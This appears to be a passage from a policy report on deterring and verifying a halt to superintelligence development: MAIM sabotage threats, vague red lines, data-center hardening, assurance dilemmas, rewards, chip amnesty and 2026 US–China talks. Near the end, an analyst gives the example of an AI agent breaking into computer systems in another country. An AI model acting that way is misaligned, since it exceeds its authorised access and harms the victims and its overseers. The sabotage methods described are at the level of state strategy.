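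Better detection would also work. If inspectors could find 40 percent of the projects in the fourth row instead of 20 percent, hiding would not be the best choice at any penalty. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, detection starts to fail at sites of this size. A coalition that can't find them would have to keep k low instead, by slowing the spread of efficient algorithms. If that also failed, a threat that worked in the first years of a halt could later start to drive projects into hiding, even with the same penalty and inspectors.

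## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Rival governments could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without a treaty or inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that they will, and propose rules to keep the threats from causing a war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Critics have replied that such threats would be hard to time and easy to evade, and might speed up the projects they are meant to stop.

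### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could resist, perhaps even a way to disable nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

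The attacks would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on a rival's project and then secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that starting with milder measures gives the target chances to back down, shows that the attacker is serious, and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

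*Superintelligence Strategy* lists ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs a chatbot. They would build large data centers in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and agree not to fortify them.

The paper describes a standoff that its authors think may soon exist anyway, and they deny advocating attacks on other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before a rival finishes its project, not in reply to aggression. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is mixed because the strikes did heavy damage but also ended inspections.

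### Whether a rival would attack

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument for a case in which the United States leads and China attacks:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence.
- If China expected this, there is about a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
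- If they did, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these estimates give a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage but the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out the possibility that a threat works so well that China never has to attack.

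The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a nuclear power helpless. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would preserve enough weapons to retaliate, and that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less need to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, writes in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, because a government may attack out of fear of a weapon that nobody can build. But Mueller also thinks China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy its work, in which case sabotage would destroy what China hoped to steal.

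Missile strikes on data centers would also break with current norms, which treat training AI as legitimate business. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that security agencies already spy on rivals' AI and prepare cyberattacks. This argument is convincing for espionage and small-scale sabotage, but it doesn't show that a leader would bomb the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response even to a severe cyberattack.

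### Judging when to strike

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies couldn't reliably tell which AI projects are dangerous. A government could therefore strike too late to stop a dangerous project, or start a war over a harmless one. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although Washington had been watching Chinese AI for years. And if China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, Washington might wrongly think it was racing to superintelligence.

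Arnold adds that spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that a breakthrough could happen too quickly for them to report it in time. States would also spread false information to seem further behind than they were. Even spying meant only to judge a rival's progress could alarm the rival, because the secrets collected could help the spy's own country catch up.

Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making such a bid, and that spies notice 80 percent of real bids but also raise an alarm over 10 percent of harmless programs. After one alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. A second, independent alarm raises it to about 77 percent. Waiting for a second alarm would prevent most mistaken attacks but would also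 miss more real bids, and it is only possible if there is time to wait.

Abecassis worries that AI systems doing their own research could produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time, saying that most projections put the process at months to years. They also blame poor visibility on the race to superintelligence in general, not on MAIM. Their point about time is reasonable, though it rests on forecasts of something that has never happened. Their point about visibility is weaker, because if governments will misread each other anyway, a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more harmful.

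Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to see what its rivals are doing, and it can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. It could threaten ordinary data centers instead, but states tend to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can begin with espionage and move to inspections later, because both sides would prefer inspections to an all-out race. That is possible, but MAIM would then be least reliable in the early years, before the inspections exist.

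### Vague red lines

A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing this at once.

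Abecassis thinks this is about the latest possible moment to react. Developers can't accurately predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research. Further training and better software tools can extend its abilities after the original training run.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Courts also manage with vague standards such as "reasonable". But they concede that a threat against artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches humans at most tasks, would be too vague to guide anyone.

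The comparison with cyberattacks is limited. A government knows whether it is about to shut down another country's power grid, and it can easily choose not to. An AI company that automates a little more of its research every month may not know when a foreign government will object. A vague line may make both sides cautious, but it can't also reassure them, because in the earlier payoff model it raises q, the chance that a state suffers the penalty despite complying.

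Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Outsiders can see these far more easily, though the world would wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of the objection, accepting that governments could adopt earlier lines if recursion proved too fast.

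### The incentive to finish first

The threat of sabotage can make speed more valuable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an objection he made earlier with two other RAND researchers: a state has reason to hurry because, if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could prevent the attack. Arnold describes a related spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to.

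Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 5 percent chance of ending a project each month. A project that needs 24 months then has a 29 percent chance of finishing, while one that needs 12 months has a 54 percent chance. But a faster project may need more chips, power and staff, which would make it easier to find and attack. If hurrying doubles the monthly risk to 10 percent, the chance of finishing in 12 months is 28 percent, so the state gains nothing by hurrying. The threat therefore encourages a race mainly when a state can speed up without becoming more visible, for example through better algorithms.

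*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that threats would instead slow AI development on both sides through mutual deterrence. War games offer a little evidence for this. In two that Abecassis describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and he had not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small. Players also have less to fear from escalation than real governments do.

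Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to spend money on defenses, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it toward safer ones. Their argument answers the charge that MAIM is pointless, but a government that expects an attack still has a reason to finish before it comes. Whether it can depends on how much of the project its rivals are able to sabotage.

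### How long sabotage would delay a project

The RAND researchers concluded that a credible threat might fail to deter a state from pursuing an AI project, because the state would lose about as much by abandoning the project as by having it sabotaged. In the payoff model, with the numbers used earlier and no other penalty, sabotage would have to destroy more than 90 percent of the project's value before complying became the better choice. Money spent on a ruined project would lower that figure somewhat.

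Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do so much damage. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone corrupts a run. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and data center operators could stop a similar attack from spreading by cutting the power. Mazarr argues that an attacker would need to hit hundreds of targets, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons.

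Some data centers may be more fragile than this suggests. An attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year, according to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The published version leaves out how the attack works, so outsiders can't check the claim. The report also warns that China could delay the replacements, since it supplies generators, transformers and other components.

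Such a delay matters most in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, so the loss of a major site could erase the American lead if the work couldn't move elsewhere. A halt lasting decades would be much harder, because the saboteurs would have to succeed repeatedly. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for only some years, until governments can replace it with a system based on verification. Repeated sabotage might achieve that, but the threat alone seems unlikely to.

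### Burying and dispersing data centers

A threatened state can also make its AI projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney mention building sites underground, spreading training across many data centers, and keeping a project's achievements secret. They treat combining hardening, secrecy and threats of massive retaliation as a real but risky option for the United States.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think burying a large data center would be too slow and expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier AI data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They also expect that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take enough time and effort to make its owner less competitive.

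This answer is good for the largest data centers but weaker for small or dispersed projects, which become more capable as algorithms improve. *Against racing to AGI* expects that frontier development will eventually stop needing large data centers. It also warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments would then be able to threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear escalation.

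Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to harden its projects, after warnings and milder attacks, as confirmation of hostile intent. The spiral model suggests that they would often be wrong, especially about a state whose data centers had already been sabotaged. Harsher action would then punish a frightened state and give it more reason to harden its projects.

Another problem, which Barnett and Scher note, is that this kind of deterrence needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Delaney therefore lists deliberately limiting cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favor. Plan A depends on strong cybersecurity, because a rival that can sabotage a laboratory could also steal a model and develop it in secret.

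Several RAND researchers recommend the resilience that MAIM tries to rule out. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that an attack would look pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience could reduce the pressure to strike first. But Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI, which would be harder to get if China hid its facilities too. Both governments would also have to reveal their hidden sites if they later agreed to limit AI.

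### Signs of hardening in 2025 and 2026

Published work from these years more often describes AI projects as poorly protected than as fortified. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax." American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes a growing gap between AI's importance to the United States and the security of the data centers that run it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that important defenses against the most capable foreign governments still lack funding.

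RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center design meant to protect AI models from foreign governments, and says builders could start today with proven technology. The design is for running finished models, not training new ones. Its main purpose is to prevent theft and tampering, so a data center that met it could still be an easy target for a missile.

Wildeford and Delaney, who warn about underground data centers, don't name one that exists, and neither do Hendrycks and Khoja. This is weak evidence that there are none, because a secret site would not appear in their essays and most of the public discussion concerns American facilities. Even if there are none, that would be little evidence of how states respond to threats, since nobody had seriously made the threat. In 2025 Abecassis saw no attempts to stop AI progress by threats or sabotage, apart from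 export controls, so companies had little reason to pay for deep tunnels.

### Hiding with and without inspections

Threats of sabotage can drive even a harmless project into hiding. Suppose a data center is worth 100 to its owner, and there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will destroy it by mistake. Its expected value is 80 if it stays in the open. If hiding it lowers its value by 15 percent but cuts the risk of attack to 5 percent, its expected value is 0.85 × 95, or about 81. The owner therefore hides it, and the rival has one more suspicious site to watch. If inspections cut the risk for open sites to 5 percent, the expected value of staying in the open rises to 95, and the owner no longer gains by hiding.

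| | Sabotage threats alone | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a penalty | A rival's judgment that a project is dangerous | An undeclared site or a forbidden training run |
| What an owner gains by openness | Perhaps less suspicion, but also an easier target | Proof of compliance and permission to operate |
| What a hidden site risks | Attack if a rival finds it and thinks it dangerous | A penalty if anyone finds it, whatever its use |
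| Why an innocent state might still hide | Fear of a mistaken attack | Fear that others will use inspections to pick targets |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, any unmonitored cluster above the size limit is a violation. Inspectors who find one don't have to judge how close it is to producing superintelligence, whereas a government acting under MAIM would. But the treaty has this advantage only if its members don't attack declared sites, and the strikes on Iraq and Iran give governments reason to doubt that members would hold back.

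Governments could bring some of this clarity to MAIM by ruling out fortified data centers early. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes formal understandings against them, like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both stayed vulnerable. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defends MAIM suggests that a government could impose such a rule alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center a rival tries to build. The reader concedes that a state could subvert MAIM by concealing and dispersing its projects.

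A ban on digging would be easier to enforce than a ban on automated research, because excavating a large site takes years and is hard to hide completely, and satellites can observe the work. Governments would give up little if the ban came before anyone had built such a site, whereas a later ban would require some government to give up an expensive bunker. The ban would not cover small data centers in ordinary buildings, which are already the hardest to detect.

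Governments may also want bunkers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Mueller notes that China and the United States might attack each other's AI facilities in a war over Taiwan to weaken the other side. A government that expected such a war would be reluctant to leave its data centers exposed. Similarly, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, in 2002 mainly because it wanted protection against countries that had never been part of the treaty.

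## Assurances and rewards for states that comply

A government may bury its data centers because it doubts that obeying the rules would keep it safe. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that such doubts weaken a threat. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes the gunman won't shoot him once he does.

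### The assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly asks why coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time, even when they can clearly carry out their threats. He argues that targets often resist because they expect to be punished whether or not they give in. He bases this on case studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, which all faced pressure over nuclear weapons.

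Pauly describes an assurance dilemma in which the more credible a threat is, the less credible the promise not to punish a state that complies tends to be. Suppose a president writes sanctions into law and calls the target's rulers evil. The target will believe the threat but also see that the president can't easily repeal the law or explain to voters why such rulers should be left in power.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, make a similar argument about power. A strong state can punish easily, so its threats are easy to believe. But the target may fear that the state will return with new demands after it gives in, when it may be weaker. They support the argument with a survey experiment about a hypothetical crisis. Respondents have far less at stake than a threatened leader, so the experiment can't show how often this fear decides real crises.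 Pauly's cases are closer to real decisions, but there are only four.

The payoff model from the first section shows how a tougher threat can backfire in this way. Suppose inspectors find half of all covert projects, the penalty is 60, and a compliant state has a 10 percent chance of suffering it anyway. Complying yields 4, open defiance −10 and hiding −15, so the state complies. If the coalition doubles the penalty in a way that also raises the risk to compliant states to 50 percent, complying yields −50 and hiding −45, so the state hides.

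### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, stayed outside the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s while they developed technology that could make bomb material. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium and Brazil announced the same in 1987, and each government told the other before it told the public.

Argentina and Brazil began to build trust under military rule, settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signing a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the air force had dug, apparently for a nuclear test.

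In 1991 Argentina and Brazil banned nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for their nuclear material. ABACC sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A separate agreement added IAEA inspections. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both kept the right to enrich uranium for peaceful uses.

This arrangement made assurance easier because each country gained as much access as it gave. But the problem was also easier than most, because neither government seems to have firmly decided to build a bomb, neither was threatening to attack the other, and both were short of money. The inspections began after more than a decade of smaller steps. The United States and China would start with less trust, and both are eager to build the technology they would be limiting.

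### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. In a first exchange within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and receive reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance toward the cost.

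Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" could have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons. The memorandum required them to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, but it did not oblige them to fight.

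Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but it needed Russia to keep its promise about Ukraine's borders after the warheads were gone and it had nothing left to trade. Russia kept that promise for about 19 years, and a halt to superintelligence might have to last longer.

Ukraine may not have been able to keep a usable arsenal. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to take control of the weapons, maintain them and survive the isolation that followed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should try, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Whether or not he was right, other governments can see that a written assurance did not protect Ukraine.

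### Sharing models, revenue and data centers

An AI agreement could also benefit states while they comply, instead of relying on promises about the distant future. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A would let other countries and companies catch up with the leaders. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo names this as one of the plan's four principles. The others are slower progress, open research and the ability to reverse course if the deal fails.

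Other proposals involve money and chips. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) would have AI companies commit in advance to sharing any extraordinary profits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it safely, and keep advanced chips from those that don't. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American program that began offering other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. That precedent also shows that civilian aid can be put to military use, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use.

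The form of a reward affects how much a member can rely on it.

| Reward | How a coalition could withdraw it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to AI models | Cut the connection | The member depends on the host's goodwill |
| A share of AI revenue | Stop the next payment | Companies and governments may dispute the amount |
| A data center in the member's own country | Seize, disable or destroy it | The member could use it for forbidden training |

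If a coalition can easily take a reward from a cheater, it can just as easily take it from a state that has complied. A compromise would be to build data centers in member countries, monitor them, and supply replacement chips each year. The coalition couldn't stop a member's AI services overnight, but it could withhold chips from a cheater, whose computing power would gradually shrink.

Mehta found that rewards help reverse nuclear programs, but a reward has to be larger when assurance is weak. In the payoff model, the state that hides at a penalty of 60 would comply for a benefit a little above 21 if compliant states faced no risk of the penalty, but it would need more than 39 if they faced a 30 percent risk. If a government thinks a reward has only a 50 percent chance of arriving, the reward must be twice as large to have the same effect.

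Chips may no longer be much of a reward for China, since Beijing has kept its companies from buying most of the H200s available to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Access to the best chipmaking tools would probably be more tempting, but those tools would also help China build an independent chip supply, which would make an agreement harder to enforce.

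### Relief in steps

Exchanging concessions in steps limits what each side can lose if the other cheats. For example, the United States could license one batch of chips when China registers its existing stock, then ease the limits on renting foreign computing power once inspectors confirm the count. Each side would still have something to withhold at every stage. The last steps would still be risky, as they were for Ukraine, and the American exit from the Iran deal showed that one government can cancel sanctions relief after years of compliance.

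Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Such restraint can reassure a rival because it requires a sacrifice, as in Kydd's model. But Kokotajlo also argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI, because Chinese AI builds heavily on American progress. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they may see the offer as a way to hold China back.

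### Amnesty for hidden chips

In Plan A, both governments offer cash and amnesty to people who reveal untracked chips. Without an amnesty, an owner who has already broken the law gains nothing by coming forward.

Suppose an owner has hidden chips worth $30 million in legal use and $60 million to a secret project. Inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding them, in which case the owner loses the chips and pays a fine. Hiding the chips is worth, on average, $48 million minus a fifth of the fine. To make declaring them the better choice, the fine must exceed $240 million if inspectors confiscate declared chips, but only $90 million if the owner can keep them under monitoring.

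To produce an accurate count, an amnesty would have to cover violations of American export controls as well as breaches of the agreement. Many unregistered chips in China were smuggled there, and their owners won't declare them if doing so leads to prosecution or a place on a US blacklist. Forgiving the smuggling would be politically difficult for Washington, and smugglers who expected an amnesty might buy more chips in the meantime. Limiting the amnesty to chips bought before a date that has already passed, with a short deadline for declaring them, would reduce that incentive.

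An individual can also reveal chips that a government wants to hide. Cash is of little use to an engineer who fears arrest at home, so the coalition might have to offer informants and their families asylum as well, as the CIA did for Chang Hsien-yi.

### Whether a deal offers either side enough

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how each side could destroy the other's computing power, but not how they would settle disputes without doing so. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees that both countries will ban it. The critique argues that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest with procedures,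 such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

The threat to destroy data centers is meant to assure both sides that neither can gain by breaking the deal. But the critic points out that a government could carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to a violation. China might do so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's does. It might also fear that an unstable American president would do the same.

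Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still improve on the present race and that he would welcome a better system for making decisions. This is a reasonable defense of the plan as a goal, but leaders would want to know how disputes would be resolved before they made their economies vulnerable to a rival.

The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. In Plan A, China signs partly because it is falling behind. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A government that doesn't expect to lose might not accept unusually invasive inspections. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but argued that a closer race would give the United States more reason to sign.

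The United States also has reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement it would give up its technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. A president who doubted that danger would see mostly losses. Shared access to AI models is also a poor reward for the country that already has the best ones.

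*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest bargain in which the two countries only warn each other of large training runs. This bargain appeals to both only while neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent, because a government that expected to win outright would lose part of its advantage by giving warning. A deal may therefore be easiest to reach while the race is close and its outcome uncertain.

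### What inspectors reveal to an attacker

Inspection can weaken assurance. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same openness can expose its weaknesses to an enemy. Sometimes no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so both keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

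Iraq's fears had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Daley applies the argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for chip counts, usage records and network traffic. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A government that fears spying will restrict the data, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis tools help with both inspection and espionage, so they don't solve the problem.

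Inspections would put small data centers at more risk than large ones, because secrecy is the main protection for small sites. Satellites can already find most data centers above about 10 megawatts, so inspectors would not reveal their locations, though they might learn which equipment an attacker should hit first.

Better detection therefore secures compliance only while complying states remain safe from attack. In the payoff model, with a penalty of 60, once inspections raise a complying state's risk of attack above one in three, it does better by openly defying the agreement.

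Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what data left the building. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tests, but nobody has shown that the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Brazil used a simpler method at its Resende enrichment plant in 2004. It hid the centrifuges behind panels, and the IAEA agreed to check the uranium in other ways.

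Reciprocity can also discourage countries from misusing inspections. If American and Chinese inspectors have equal access to each other's data centers, either country would risk retaliation if it used what it learned to plan an attack. A small state lacks this protection and might accept inspectors from neutral countries more readily, but MIRI's draft would let the United States and China each verify compliance for themselves.

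### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have started to talk, but about much less than this. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology (the White House uses "Super Intelligence"). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first round of talks, and the governments set the next for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

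*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

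Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

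So far the United States and China have announced no limits on AI development, so there are no penalties for breaking them or rewards for keeping them. Chris McGuire, the former US official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that both leaders want regulations.

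The incident channel could still test assurances on a small scale. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A prompt warning could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But if either government responded to an honest report with new sanctions, the other would have good reason not to report the next accident.
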